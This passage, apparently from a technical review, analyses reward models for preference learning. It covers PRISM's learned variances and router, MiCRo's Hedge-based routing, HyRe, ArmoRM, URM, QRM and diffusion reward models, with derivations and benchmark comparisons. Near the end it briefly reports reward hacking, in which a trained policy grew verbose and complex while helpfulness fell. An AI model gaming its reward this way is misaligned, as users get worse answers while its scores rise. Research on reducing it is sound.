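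The optimiser weakens the gate further. Zhou and colleagues train with AdamW, which divides each parameter's gradient by a running measure of that gradient's recent size. If 1/S shrinks all of an expert's gradients equally, AdamW largely undoes the reduction. The contrast between low-variance and high-variance comparisons remains, but 1/S differs by only 4 per cent between deviations of 0.3 and 0.45.

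The bounds also affect how quickly the deviation can change. The logistic function in the second head flattens near both limits, so the same change in the head's raw output moves the deviation about eight times less at 0.45 than at 2.65, the middle of the range. An expert whose deviations have settled near the lower limit will be slow to raise them when it is trained on conflicting labels.

### Several experts and an unwritten loss

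The calculation so far covers one expert. How the variance affects several experts depends on how the loss combines them, and the paper does not write out the first-stage loss for all of them. Its text says that the first stage gives every expert equal weight and optimises "the mixture likelihood", but its appendix derives the gradients only for −log P with a single expert. With K experts, at least two losses would fit part of that description:

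L₁ = −log((1/K) Σₖ Pₖ)

L₂ = −(1/K) Σₖ log Pₖ

L₁ is the standard mixture likelihood, and it divides the credit for each comparison among the experts, as MiCRo does. L₂ trains every expert separately on every comparison. L₁ is the more likely reading because Zhou and colleagues write that experts "bid" for data according to their confidence, which fits L₁ but not L₂. They also describe one of their baselines as a uniformly weighted sum of Bradley-Terry losses, the same form as L₂, which suggests that they meant something else for PRISM. Anyone reproducing the method would need to check the loss in the public code repository linked in the paper.

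The choice between L₁ and L₂ makes a large difference to the gate. Suppose there are two experts, and the first scores the annotator's chosen response 3 points above the rejected one, while the second scores it 3 points below. Under L₂, ignoring the constant 1/K, raising the second expert's deviations from 0.3 to 5.0 cuts its step from 0.92 to 0.15. Under L₁, the step is also multiplied by the expert's share of the credit. With deviations of 0.3, the second expert gives the annotator's choice a probability of only 0.05, so its share is 0.05 and its step is 0.048. With deviations of 5.0, the probability rises to 0.34 and the share to 0.26, which offsets most of the drop in the gradient and leaves a step of 0.038.

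If PRISM uses L₁, dividing the credit already protects each expert from labels that fit another expert much better, so the variance adds little protection. The variance would matter more when no expert fits a label well, because the shares must add up to one and some expert must still receive credit. Holding all the deviations at a constant value during the first stage would show how much the learned variances contribute to specialisation. Zhou and colleagues' comparison of reward formulas in policy training doesn't test this, because the variant that uses only the mean scores takes them from experts already trained with variances.

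### A large gap with a large spread

Comparisons constrain only the ratio m/S, which has to be 0.41 to match a 60–40 split. Two experts can therefore fit the labels equally well while making different predictions. An expert with a gap of 0.42 and deviations of 0.3 predicts that the two jokes are nearly equal in quality, while one with a gap of 1.84 and deviations of 5.0 predicts a clear difference with a great deal of uncertainty.

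An even split is worse because an expert can fit it only with a gap of zero, where the formula gives one half for any variance and the gradient on the variance is zero. If annotators divide evenly over the risky joke and an expert has settled on a gap of zero, further votes on that pair will not raise the expert's variance.

Shared parameters help because an expert applies the same weights to every vector h, so it can't fit a separate gap and variance to each pair. Suppose the mean head's linear rule predicts choices well on most prompts but is overconfident on requests for sarcasm. The mean head may be unable to shrink the gaps there without making predictions worse elsewhere, but the second head can raise the deviations if the vectors for those requests have something in common. The learned variance can then indicate the kinds of input on which the expert's scores predict choices less reliably.

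Even so, the overall scale remains free. Multiply all of an expert's means by a number c greater than 1, and replace each variance σ² with

c²σ² + (c² − 1) · 4/π

S then also grows by the factor c, and every choice probability stays the same. For example, an expert with a deviation of 0.5 for every response makes the same predictions as one with doubled means and a deviation of 2.2 for every response. PRISM's heads can represent both, since the bias bₖ alone can set a constant deviation. When deviations differ between responses, the second head may only be able to approximate the change.

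*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) proves a closely related result for a model that uses Φ instead of the logistic function. In that model, multiplying all the means and standard deviations by the same positive number changes no choice probability. In PRISM's formula, changes in the variances can still compensate for larger means, and the fixed 1 inside S only affects how the variances have to change.

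The bounds on PRISM's deviations limit the problem without removing it. S can vary only between 1.03 and 4.54, so rescaling can inflate the means by at most a factor of 4.4. Initialisation and the length of training also influence where an expert ends up in that range. AdamW normally pulls weights towards zero, which favours smaller means and, with them, smaller deviations. This effect would be consistent with the low values that Zhou and colleagues measured, but it would reflect the training settings rather than anything annotators had expressed.

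The scale matters when someone uses the mean and the variance separately. Suppose response A has a mean of 1 and a variance of 1, and response B has a mean of 0 and a variance of 0.25. If the effective reward is the mean minus the variance, A scores 0 and B scores −0.25, so A ranks higher. Doubling the means and adjusting the variances by the rule above gives A a mean of 2 and a variance of 7.8, and B a mean of 0 and a variance of 4.8. The probability that an annotator prefers A is still 0.69, but A now scores −5.8 and B −4.8, so B ranks higher. Two reward models that agree on every comparison could therefore train a policy in opposite directions. Tuning the penalty for each trained model would reduce this risk, because the right penalty depends on the scale that training happened to reach.

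Fang and colleagues also show that the ambiguity has practical effects. They trained models that output a mean and a variance, using four datasets in which several annotators or automated judges had compared each pair of responses. The label was the share of votes for each response. Even with this information about disagreement, the learned means and deviations remained strongly correlated, and the models did about as well as ordinary Bradley-Terry models. For instance, the versions built on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model scored 73.2 per cent on RewardBench after training on one dataset and 78.7 per cent after training on another, while the Bradley-Terry versions scored 71.7 and 79.4 per cent.

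Their solution is to add labels on single responses. Each label records whether a response's quality exceeds a low threshold and whether it exceeds a high one. Suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1, and a response has an 84 per cent chance of exceeding the first and a 50 per cent chance of exceeding the second. Its mean must then be 1, and −1 must lie one standard deviation below the mean, so the standard deviation is 2. The fixed thresholds set the scale, which comparisons alone leave undetermined. With these anchor labels, the correlation between means and deviations weakened, and RewardBench accuracy on the same two datasets rose to between 78.4 and 83.8 per cent, depending on the dataset and the source of the labels. On a second benchmark, however, two of the anchored models trained on the first dataset scored 56.3 and 58.2 per cent, below Bradley-Terry's 59.3.

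Fang and colleagues got the anchor labels from models rather than people. They took scores from an existing reward model or from DeepSeek language models acting as judges, and checked whether each score passed the thresholds. None of the baselines received these labels, so part of the gain in accuracy may come from copying a stronger judge rather than from fixing the scale. The labels also affect what the variance means, because one score per response from an outside judge doesn't show how much people disagree about that response. The anchored deviation therefore partly measures how well the new model can predict the judge.

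## Choosing which experts count for a given prompt

A router turns a request into one weight per expert. In PRISM, the frozen language model processes the prompt and any added context, and the router takes the hidden vector hₓ at the last token:

π(x) = softmax(W · hₓ)

The softmax function produces positive weights that sum to one. PRISM's router consists only of the matrix W, while MiCRo's also has a hidden layer of 128 units. Neither router takes the responses as input, so the same weights apply to both responses in a pair.

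### Why the prompt alone is not enough

Suppose a comedian and a teacher both type "tell me a joke about funerals". The router gives identical weights for both, so the model must rank the same two jokes the same way for each person. RPR consists entirely of such cases, paired by opposed criteria, so a model that takes only the prompt and the responses gets exactly one ranking in each pair right, whatever its experts have learned.

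Adding the criterion to the text removes most of the difficulty. Pitis and colleagues found that this raised accuracy on RPR from 52 to 88 per cent for UltraRM, an ordinary 13-billion-parameter reward model. A 7-billion-parameter model they fine-tuned on examples that included the criterion reached 98.5 per cent. RPR's pairs are easy to judge once the criterion is known, so real requests will probably be harder.

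Pitis and colleagues also split the error in a predicted reward gap into error from misjudging the responses under a given context and error from giving the possible contexts the wrong weights. In a mixture, these correspond roughly to the errors of the experts and of the router. In the dark joke example, the humour expert puts the risky joke 1.8 points ahead and the safety expert puts it 2.0 points behind. With the right weights of 0.8 for humour and 0.2 for safety, the risky joke leads by 1.04. If the router weights them equally, it trails by 0.10, even though the experts' scores are unchanged.

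Shen and colleagues supply the context by adding a sentence to the prompt. For RPR, they use the criterion that comes with each pair, such as a request for "clear and easy-to-follow instructions" for building a web page. HelpSteer2 has no such criteria, so they wrote one fixed sentence for each of its five attributes, such as a request for an expansive, detailed response for verbosity. The router therefore only has to distinguish between five known sentences on HelpSteer2, which is much easier than working out what a user wants from a conversation.

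### MiCRo's Hedge update

MiCRo first trains a router and the experts together on comparisons without context. It then freezes the experts and adjusts the router on a small set of comparisons with context. For each of these, it calculates the weight each expert should have had and trains the router to produce those weights.

Let ωₖ be the router's current weight for expert k, pₖ the probability that the expert gave to the annotator's choice, and Lₖ = −log pₖ the expert's loss. The target weights f minimise

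Σₖ fₖLₖ + τ · KL(f ‖ ω)

The first term favours experts that predicted the choice well. The second charges for moving away from the current weights, and the temperature τ sets the size of the charge. This is the same trade-off as in policy training with a KL penalty, and the solution has the same form:

fₖ = ωₖe^(−Lₖ/τ) / Σⱼ ωⱼe^(−Lⱼ/τ)

This is the Hedge algorithm, a standard method for combining predictions from several sources. Since e^(−Lₖ/τ) equals pₖ^(1/τ), setting τ to 1 gives

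fₖ = ωₖpₖ / Σⱼ ωⱼpⱼ

which is Bayes' rule. The current weight is the prior probability that expert k has the right standard, pₖ is the likelihood of the observed choice, and fₖ is the posterior. It is also the formula that divides the credit for a comparison among experts in the first stage. De Rooij, van Erven and colleagues (2013), in *Follow the Leader If You Can, Hedge If You Must*, describe the same equivalence in terms of a learning rate, which is 1/τ here. They also show that as the learning rate grows without limit, Hedge puts all the weight on whichever expert has the smallest loss so far.

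MiCRo is close to that limit, since Shen and colleagues set τ to 0.001 for HelpSteer2 and 0.0001 for RPR. At 0.001, two equally weighted experts with probabilities of 0.61 and 0.60 receive target weights in a ratio of about 15 million to one. The target for each comparison is therefore almost always just the expert that predicted that choice most confidently. Any blending comes from the router, which has to give similar weights to similar prompts even when their targets differ.

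Taking the winner of each comparison separately can favour the wrong expert. Suppose that for one kind of request, expert 1 ranks 90 per cent of pairs correctly, always with a gap of 2 points. Expert 2 ranks only 60 per cent correctly but always with a gap of 6, and the two make their mistakes independently. When expert 2 is right, it gives the correct choice a probability of 0.998, while expert 1 gives it at most 0.88, so expert 2 gets the whole target. If the router can't tell these pairs apart, it will learn weights of 0.4 and 0.6, and the mixture will be right only when expert 2 is, 60 per cent of the time. At a temperature of 1, repeated updates would leave expert 2 with about 4 per cent of the weight, because it gives the correct choice a very low probability when it is wrong. The mixture would then be right 90 per cent of the time.

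A small amount of context helps a lot. With 50 labelled examples for each of nine attributes (450 in total), MiCRo's average accuracy on RPR rose from about 0.705 to 0.841. The paper's main results list 0.822 for RPR with the same number of examples, without an explanation for the difference. On HelpSteer2, accuracy levelled off at around 0.785 with 250 examples.

The router still performs well below the best individual experts. Picking the best head for each RPR attribute by test accuracy gives an average accuracy of 0.921. For creativity, the best head scores 0.90, while the routed mixture scores 0.63 with 50 examples and 0.67 with 150. Picking heads by test accuracy somewhat inflates their scores, but a gap this large suggests that the problem lies more in the router's weights than in the experts.

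### Reweighting from labelled examples

HyRe, which Lee, Williams and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting*, weights its experts using a few comparisons that the user has labelled, without a router. The experts are up to 100 scoring heads trained on a shared network, each with a fixed, randomly initialised function added to its output to keep the heads different. To adapt to a new user or task, HyRe gives each head a weight proportional to e^(−L), where L is the number of labelled comparisons that the head got wrong. After five comparisons, a head with no mistakes has e², or about 7.4, times the weight of a head with two. The weights stay the same for every later prompt from that user.

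If L were the negative log-likelihood, this too would be Bayes' rule. Lee and colleagues count mistakes instead because that loss has no upper limit, so one confident error or mislabelled example can remove a good head. On one set of prompts that a model should refuse to answer, ten examples raised accuracy from 58.6 to 71.3 per cent with mistake counts, but only to 62.3 per cent with the log-likelihood. Among the temperatures they tried, 1 worked best with five or more examples. At 0.1 or below, the weights collapsed onto one head and further examples helped little.

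Reweighting can only select among behaviours the heads already have. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, adapting to harmlessness with HyRe raised harmlessness accuracy from 50.9 to 57.7 per cent, whereas fine-tuning reached 73.3 per cent. But fine-tuning cut helpfulness accuracy to 32.1 per cent, while HyRe kept it at 64.2 per cent.

Shen and colleagues also applied HyRe's method to MiCRo's heads, using labelled test examples for each attribute. This scored 0.897 on RPR, compared with 0.822 for MiCRo's own router and 0.682 for HyRe with its usual heads. MiCRo's heads are evidently good, and choosing among them with labelled examples from the target task is more reliable than using the router. However, this method needs new labels for every user or task, while a trained router can respond to a context sentence that was not in its training data.

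MiCRo's routing produced smaller gains in an independent test. In *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026) trained several mixtures on general preference data, then adapted only the router with 50 RPR examples per attribute. Average accuracy over seven attributes rose by 9.35 points to 53.3 per cent for MiCRo and by 5.98 points to 49.5 per cent for HyRe. They traced the weak result to the first stage of training. When they trained MiCRo on questions from Reddit, it weighted its experts almost equally for every prompt, and the experts were no better than average on the topics the router associated with them.

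The entropy term in MiCRo's loss, which pulls the weights towards equality on every prompt, is a plausible cause. Wang and colleagues replaced it with three other terms. One makes the weights for each prompt uneven, the second balances the experts' average use over a batch, and the third penalises experts whose reward gaps are correlated. With the same architecture and adaptation method, 50 examples raised accuracy by 25.81 points to 72.1 per cent, but accuracy on the general data fell from 84.7 to 83.8 per cent. A mixture with neither the entropy term nor its three replacements gained 9.57 points, about as much as MiCRo, so removing the entropy term is not enough without also making the experts differ.

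### PRISM's second stage

PRISM freezes its experts after the first stage and trains only the router, for three passes over the data. Instead of calculating target weights, it adjusts W to make the observed choices as probable as possible. For a chosen response w and a rejected response l, the probability is

P = Σₖ Σⱼ πₖ(x) πⱼ(x) pₖⱼ

pₖⱼ = Φ((μₖ(w) − μⱼ(l)) / √(σₖ(w)² + σⱼ(l)²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. (The paper also adds a tiny constant under the root to avoid division by zero.) The double sum covers every pairing of an expert for the winner with an expert for the loser. It is the probability that a score drawn from the winner's whole mixture exceeds one drawn independently from the loser's. MiCRo uses only same-expert terms, so whichever expert scores the winner also scores the loser.

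Zhou and colleagues include the cross terms because a prompt may call for several criteria, and a choice may have a "cross-dimensional" explanation. For example, someone might choose the risky joke because they value its humor more than the safe joke's safety. They also argue that summing over all pairings gives the router smoother and more informative gradients.

This reasoning assumes that a score of 2 from the humour expert can be compared with a score of 1 from the safety expert, but nothing in the first stage makes their scores comparable. Bradley-Terry training uses only the difference between one expert's scores for two responses to the same prompt, so adding 7 to all of an expert's scores changes none of its predictions. PRISM's mean heads have no separate constant term, but any part of the hidden vector that is the same for both responses can shift their scores in the same way, and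 this shift can vary from prompt to prompt. Each expert's zero point therefore depends largely on how training started.

For example, suppose two equally weighted experts both score the winner 1 point above the loser, and every score has a standard deviation of 0.3. Expert 1 gives the winner 2 and the loser 1, while expert 2 gives them −5 and −6.

| Expert for the winner | Expert for the loser | Difference in means | Probability |
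|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 2 | 8 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | −6 | 0.00 |

The same-expert terms alone give 0.99, but the average of all four terms is about 0.75. Both experts prefer the same response, yet the model predicts that about a quarter of annotators would choose the other one. Adding 7 to expert 2's scores would bring the average back to 0.99. With deviations of 0.3, PRISM's lower limit, an offset of only 2 is enough to give 0.75.

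The offset also affects what the router learns. If expert 1 has weight w, the full sum in this example is roughly 0.99 − 0.98·w(1 − w). It is lowest when the weights are equal and rises towards 0.99 as either expert's weight approaches 1. Training can therefore push the router to pick one expert even when both agree.

With several experts, an offset between their zero points can change which response wins. If the zero points are far apart, each pair of cross terms adds up to a constant, so the ranking depends on the same-expert terms, which have weights of πₖ². Suppose one expert has a weight of 0.45 and strongly prefers A, while two others have weights of 0.275 each and strongly prefer B. Weighting each expert's own comparison by πₖ gives A a probability of 0.45, so B wins. A wins under the full sum, with a probability of 0.53, because squaring the weights favours the largest one.

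The two stages are also inconsistent in how they turn scores into probabilities. Suppose an expert's mean scores for two responses differ by 1, and each score has a standard deviation of 0.3. The first stage gives the higher-scored response a probability of 0.72, because the Bradley-Terry model adds randomness to the choice itself. The second stage leaves out that randomness and gives 0.99. If the annotator chose the other response, the expert's loss would be 1.3 by the first formula and 4.7 by the second. The second stage therefore trains the router as if the experts were much more certain than the first stage made them.

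Using only same-expert terms, weighted by πₖ, would remove the zero-point problem. Subtracting each expert's average score over several responses to the same prompt would also remove it, but would require generating those responses. Zhou and colleagues do not report either variant, so the effect of the cross terms on PRISM's accuracy is unknown. It could be small if the experts' zero points are close together.

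The trained router's weights look sensible. It gives the experts that Zhou and colleagues labelled objective most of the weight on scientific rigour and factual accuracy, and little on humour or verbosity. It spreads the weight more widely for creativity and storytelling. These tests can include the criterion in the router's input, so the pattern partly shows that the router responds to the criterion's wording. Offsets may also have made the weights more uneven than the experts' abilities alone would justify.

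Weights alone also don't show which experts decide the outcome. An expert with a weight of 0.6 and a reward gap of 0.1 contributes 0.06 to the average gap, while one with a weight of 0.2 and a gap of 2 contributes 0.4. *Beyond Routing Weights* (Wang, Mu and colleagues, 2026) recommends using this product of weight and gap. In one trained mixture, experts agreed with the whole model on 78 per cent of the comparisons where they had the most weight, and on 93 per cent of comparisons selected by the product instead. Removing the expert changed about 8 per cent of decisions in either case, so the product was no better at finding comparisons that depended on a single expert. A plot of PRISM's contributions would still be more informative than one of its weights, and the experts' zero points would not distort it because the product uses gaps rather than absolute rewards.

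### How much accuracy improves

Zhou and colleagues compare PRISM with MiCRo and a single Bradley-Terry score, all built on the same 3-billion-parameter model. RM-Bench tests whether a reward model can detect subtle errors without being misled by style.

| Test set | Single score | MiCRo | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 0.763 | 0.783 | 0.791 |
| RPR | 0.659 | 0.822 | 0.832 |
| RewardBench | 0.899 | 0.902 | 0.918 |
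| RM-Bench | 0.686 | 0.708 | 0.729 |

PRISM has the highest average on all four, but its lead over MiCRo on the first two is too small to mean much. The nine RPR attributes have 699 test pairs in total, so an accuracy near 0.83 has a standard error of about 1.4 points. MiCRo's average also counts each attribute equally, while PRISM's counts each test pair equally. Using equal weights for both gives 0.838 and 0.822. The differences are larger on some individual attributes, with PRISM leading by 10 points on factual accuracy and scientific rigour but trailing by 18 on user-friendliness. With an 8-billion-parameter base model, the RPR scores are 0.850 for PRISM and 0.844 for MiCRo.

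In the HelpSteer2 comparison, the figures for MiCRo and the single score are also identical to those Shen and colleagues had published, and they seem to come from a smaller test set than PRISM's. PRISM's 0.7721 on helpfulness corresponds to 674 correct out of 873 pairs. The single score's 0.7838 matches no whole number out of 873 but fits 145 out of 185, and its other four scores fit similarly small sets. A difference of 0.8 points between results on different test sets is weak evidence of which model is better.

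The general benchmarks are better evidence for PRISM, since they weren't built from the attributes used in training. On RewardBench, nearly all of its advantage over MiCRo comes from difficult chat questions, where PRISM scores 0.827 and MiCRo 0.754. Their scores differ by less than one point in the other three categories. On RM-Bench, PRISM leads the single score by 4.3 points overall, though it gets only half of the hardest comparisons right.

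The single score trails MiCRo by 16 points on RPR, far more than on the other test sets. Most of that gap comes from the single score's training labels, which contradicted one another and didn't indicate which criterion applied. When Shen and colleagues trained a single score on the general Preference-700K data instead, it reached 0.800 on the same test, against 0.811 for MiCRo after first-stage training on general data. A developer who wants a reward model that responds to stated criteria could therefore get most of the benefit without a mixture, by avoiding contradictory labels or by including the criterion with each label.

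A single score can do this well only if the model producing it has access to the criterion, and the published results suggest that it did. ArmoRM, an existing reward model that combines scores for named attributes, gets 95 per cent of the humour pairs right in Shen and colleagues' test but only 14 per cent in the test in *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*. Since ArmoRM was already trained, the most likely explanation is that the first test included the criterion in the text to be scored and the second did not. If so, the frozen language model's output reflected the criterion before the router chose any weights, and some of the accuracy credited to routing comes from that model.

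## Experts trained on ratings of named attributes

If people or language models have already rated answers on named attributes such as helpfulness and safety, developers can train an expert for each attribute instead of discovering experts from conflicting comparisons. Each expert learns to predict an absolute rating rather than the winner of a comparison. Three models from 2024 established this approach. ArmoRM predicts a single value for each attribute, while the Uncertainty-aware Reward Model (URM) and the Quantile Reward Model (QRM) predict a distribution.

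### ArmoRM

In *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) wanted developers to be able to see why a reward model favours an answer. Developers who saw that 60 per cent of a score came from length, for instance, could change the weights. The team froze FsfairX, an existing 8-billion-parameter reward model, and fitted one linear head per attribute to its output. Because the network was frozen, this was ordinary linear regression, which they ran on a CPU.

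The ratings came from eight datasets and covered 19 attributes. Some datasets used a scale of 0 to 4, others 1 to 10, and one only recorded whether a response was safe, so the team converted everything to a scale of 0 to 1. No response had ratings for all 19 attributes, so the loss excluded missing ratings. Similar attributes from different datasets had separate heads. Helpfulness had two, because 200 people in the United States rated it in one dataset and GPT-4 rated it in another.

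Most of the attributes correlated strongly with verbosity, so any weighted average of them would have favoured long answers. To prevent this, Wang, Xiong and colleagues subtract a multiple of the verbosity score from each attribute:

r′ₖ = rₖ − λₖ · r(verbosity)

They choose λₖ so that the adjusted score has no correlation with verbosity across a reference dataset. Suppose λ is 0.6 for helpfulness. A long answer with a helpfulness of 0.8 and a verbosity of 0.9 drops to 0.26, while a shorter one with 0.7 and 0.5 drops only to 0.40 and now ranks higher. But λₖ is the same for every prompt, so it penalizes length as much in a detailed contract as in the answer to a yes-or-no question. The correlation may also reappear on answers that differ from the reference data, such as those from a policy in training.

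The last part is a gate, which turns the prompt into weights gₖ, as PRISM's router does. The final score and the choice probability are

R = Σₖ gₖ(x) · r′ₖ

P(A preferred to B) = logistic(β · (R(A) − R(B)))

Training on comparisons adjusts only the gate and the multiplier β, which starts at 100 because gaps between ratings on a 0-to-1 scale are small. *reward-lens* (2026) measured average gaps of 0.02 to 0.10 between paired answers in the released ArmoRM. With β at 100, a gap of 0.02 gives a probability of 0.88 that the higher-scored answer is preferred.

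Unlike MiCRo, ArmoRM can average the experts' scores, because the ratings keep the experts distinct. It also avoids PRISM's zero-point problem, since a constant added to all of one attribute's scores cancels in the difference between two responses' scores.

ArmoRM scored 90.8 on the four main categories of RewardBench, while FsfairX's category scores average 84.7. The paper's headline score of 89.0 includes a fifth category, which later papers usually leave out. Accuracy rose from 86.4 to 97.3 per cent on reasoning and from 65.1 to 76.8 per cent on difficult chat questions, but fell slightly on ordinary chat. Wang, Xiong and colleagues credit the design, but they didn't test the heads with fixed weights or train an ordinary score on the same additional data, so their results don't show how much of the gain came from the gate.

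### A mean and a variance for each attribute

Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model*, added a spread to each attribute. Their model, URM, predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each of the five HelpSteer2 attributes. They trained the whole network and tried two losses for a rating R. The first is the negative log-likelihood of a normal distribution, leaving out a constant:

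log σ + (R − μ)² / (2σ²)

The second draws a random score from the predicted distribution and takes its squared distance from the rating. Averaged over many draws, this equals

(μ − R)² + σ²

Suppose similar responses receive ratings of 1 and 3 equally often. Training with either loss leads to a predicted mean of 2. The likelihood loss also leads to a standard deviation σ of 1, which matches the spread of the ratings. The sampled loss, however, always falls as σ shrinks, whatever the ratings are. Lou and colleagues derive this result and report that σ fell to around 0.01 in practice.

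The table shows average RewardBench scores for versions built on two existing reward models.

| Version | Built on FsfairX | Built on Skywork |
|---|---|---|
| Existing reward model | 84.4 | 92.5 |
| One value per attribute | 88.3 | 92.0 |
| Mean and variance, likelihood | 87.6 | 91.7 |
| Mean and variance, sampled loss | 89.9 | 92.9 |

The sampled version of URM scores best, but its variance has almost vanished. The likelihood version keeps a meaningful variance and scores slightly worse than a model that predicts a single value per attribute. Lou and colleagues suggest that the random draws make the sampled version more robust, which is plausible, but part of its advantage comes from averaging the weights of two trained copies, which they did not do for the likelihood version. URM's headline score of 92.9 is therefore not evidence that modelling the spread of ratings improves rankings.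 Lou and colleagues used the likelihood version for their work on uncertainty.

They measure a response's aleatoric uncertainty by summing the variances of its five attributes, which they assume are independent. But HelpSteer2's helpfulness and correctness ratings are highly correlated, so the sum probably counts much of the same uncertainty twice.

For epistemic uncertainty, they train an ensemble of three URMs with different random seeds and take the largest gap between its members' rewards. If the members score a joke at 3.1, 2.9 and 1.4, the uncertainty is 1.7. They also try the largest variance that any member outputs, which they describe as covering both kinds of uncertainty. But this second measure doesn't depend on the members' means, so it would stay the same however far apart the members' scores were.

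Lou and colleagues tested the ensemble on multiplication problems such as 233 × 6124, which they used as out-of-distribution data. Both measures were much higher on these problems than on HelpSteer2 examples. The three problems they print all have correct answers, so the uncertainty seems to reflect the models' difficulty with arithmetic rather than mistakes in the responses. This is an easy test because bare multiplication looks nothing like the conversations in HelpSteer2. A more useful result is that accuracy on 2,000 held-out prompts rose when they discarded responses with high uncertainty.

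### Nineteen quantiles for each attribute

URM predicts a normal distribution, which has only one peak, so it can't represent an attribute on which raters split into two groups. In *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF*, Dorka (2024) instead predicts 19 quantiles of each rating, from the 5th percentile to the 95th. He uses ArmoRM's 19 attributes and the same frozen network, for a total of 361 linear heads.

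Each head has an asymmetric loss. For the 90th percentile, the loss is 0.9 per point of error when the rating is above the prediction and 0.1 per point when it is below. The average loss is lowest when nine ratings in ten fall below the prediction. Because the heads train separately, the predicted 60th percentile for a response can fall below its predicted 50th.

Dorka then trains a gate on comparisons, as in ArmoRM, using the mean of the combined quantiles as the score. QRM scored 91.2 on RewardBench, compared with ArmoRM's 90.8. It was ahead in three categories and behind in safety. Dorka suspects that QRM handles conflicting annotations better, but the 0.4-point difference is too small to show this, because each score has a standard error of about 0.6 points with just under 3,000 test pairs. The training data also contained few direct conflicts, since Dorka leaves training on several annotators'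 raw labels for the same response to future work.

### Averaging quantiles is not mixing distributions

To combine the attributes, QRM averages their quantiles with the gate's weights:

Q(τ) = Σₖ gₖ · Qₖ(τ)

QRM's formula averages the attributes' values at each percentile. The result is not a mixture distribution, although Dorka calls it one and describes the reward distribution as potentially multimodal. In a mixture, each score would be drawn from a single attribute's distribution, with the attribute picked at random according to the weights.

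Suppose two attributes have equal weights and normal distributions with a standard deviation of 0.5. One is centred at 2, perhaps because a joke is very funny, and the other at −2 because the joke is risky. The quantiles of a normal distribution are μ + σz, where z is the matching quantile of the standard normal distribution. Averaging the two attributes' quantiles gives 0 + 0.5z, the quantiles of a single bell curve centred at zero.

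| | True mixture | Averaged quantiles |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0 | 0 |
| Standard deviation | 2.06 | 0.5 |
| Peaks | −2 and 2 | 0 |
| 10th percentile | −2.42 | −0.64 |
| Chance of a score between −0.5 and 0.5 | 0.1% | 68% |

The mixture's variance is 4.25, the sum of a within-expert variance of 0.25 and a between-expert variance of 4. Averaging the quantiles removes the between-expert part, so the joke on which the attributes disagree most looks the same as one that is reliably mediocre on both. Dorka uses the reward distribution to train risk-averse policies, but the low quantiles would not reflect this kind of conflict.

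Averaging the quantiles does not remove raters' disagreement about a single attribute. Suppose half the raters give a joke 0 for humour and half give it 1, while everyone gives it 0.5 for safety. The humour quantiles jump from 0 to 1 at the median, so with equal weights the averaged quantiles jump from 0.25 to 0.75. The combined distribution still has two peaks, but they are half as far apart as the humour peaks.

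RewardBench can't detect any of this, because it uses only the mean, which is the same under both methods. Because the mean wouldn't change, QRM could produce a true mixture without retraining. It would pool all 361 values, giving each value of attribute k a weight of gₖ/19, instead of averaging the quantiles.

A mixture is a poor fit if quality is a weighted sum of attributes, because a funny but risky joke then has a middling total with no uncertainty about it. A mixture makes sense if each attribute stands for a standard that some user might apply alone, which is closer to PRISM's interpretation. The attributes must also be rated on comparable scales. If raters typically give 0.9 for safety and 0.4 for complexity, a mixture of the raw ratings would show conflict on nearly every response, so developers would first have to subtract each attribute's average.

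It is unclear how often ratings of a single attribute conflict. In *Diffusion Reward Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) analysed the individual helpfulness ratings behind HelpSteer2 and found separate clusters of ratings for 28 per cent of responses, and both low and high ratings for 24 per cent. But with only a few raters per response, gaps between ratings appear by chance. If three raters each give the ratings 0 to 4 with probabilities of 10, 20, 40, 20 and 10 per cent, 40 per cent of responses will have an unused rating between two used ones, even though the underlying distribution has a single peak.

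### Later models

Wang, He and colleagues replaced the quantile heads with a diffusion model, which turns random noise step by step into a set of 19 ratings. Repeating this 32 times gives a sample of the distribution, which can have any shape. Each draw covers all the attributes, so the model can also represent how they vary together. But each training example has ratings for only some of the attributes, so the data contain little information about how attributes from different datasets are related. The model averages the 19 ratings in each draw to get a reward. If a joke is always high on humour and low on safety, every draw gives a middling score, and the conflict between attributes disappears here too.

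Their results on newer benchmarks are unfavourable to the 2024 models. The average covers six tests:

| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| ArmoRM | 62.3 |
| QRM (Llama 3.1 version) | 64.1 |
| FsfairX | 64.3 |
| URM | 66.1 |
| Diffusion model | 66.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (8B) | 76.9 |

ArmoRM scores below FsfairX, the model it was built on, and beats it on only two of the six tests. Its large gain on the original RewardBench has not carried over to these tests. The diffusion model is level with URM, and a version trained only on comparisons does almost as well, at 65.8. Skywork-Reward-V2, an ordinary single-score model, leads by more than ten points, but its developers had far more training data. The table therefore suggests that data matter more than the form of the output, not that single scores are better.

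In *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) put a comparison head and several attribute heads on one network and trained all of it on both comparisons and ratings. With a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, 40,000 comparisons and 20,000 rated responses, joint training raised the attribute heads' RewardBench score from 66.0 to 79.9 and the comparison head's from 68.5 to 77.8.

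Joint training also reduced reward hacking. When Zhang and colleagues trained a small policy against an ordinary reward model, its responses became more complex and verbose while helpfulness, correctness and coherence fell. With the jointly trained model, all five attributes improved, as did the score from a separate gold reward model. The gold score is better evidence because the attribute scores came from the jointly trained model's own heads. Using the comparison head alone worked about as well as averaging it with the attribute heads. Ratings can therefore improve a reward model by shaping its internal representation, even if developers discard the attribute heads after training.

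This may be a weakness of ArmoRM and PRISM, which both freeze the network. *Pragma-VL* (2026) reports a related result for a model that handles images and text. Policy training brought only marginal gains when the attribute heads were trained first and then frozen while a small network learned to combine them, and the parallel design did better.

ArmoRM's heads have also been used outside reward modelling benchmarks. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) uses them as ready-made objectives. It trains policies on blends of two attributes, then tests the policies partly on attributes absent from training.

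### What ratings add and what they cost

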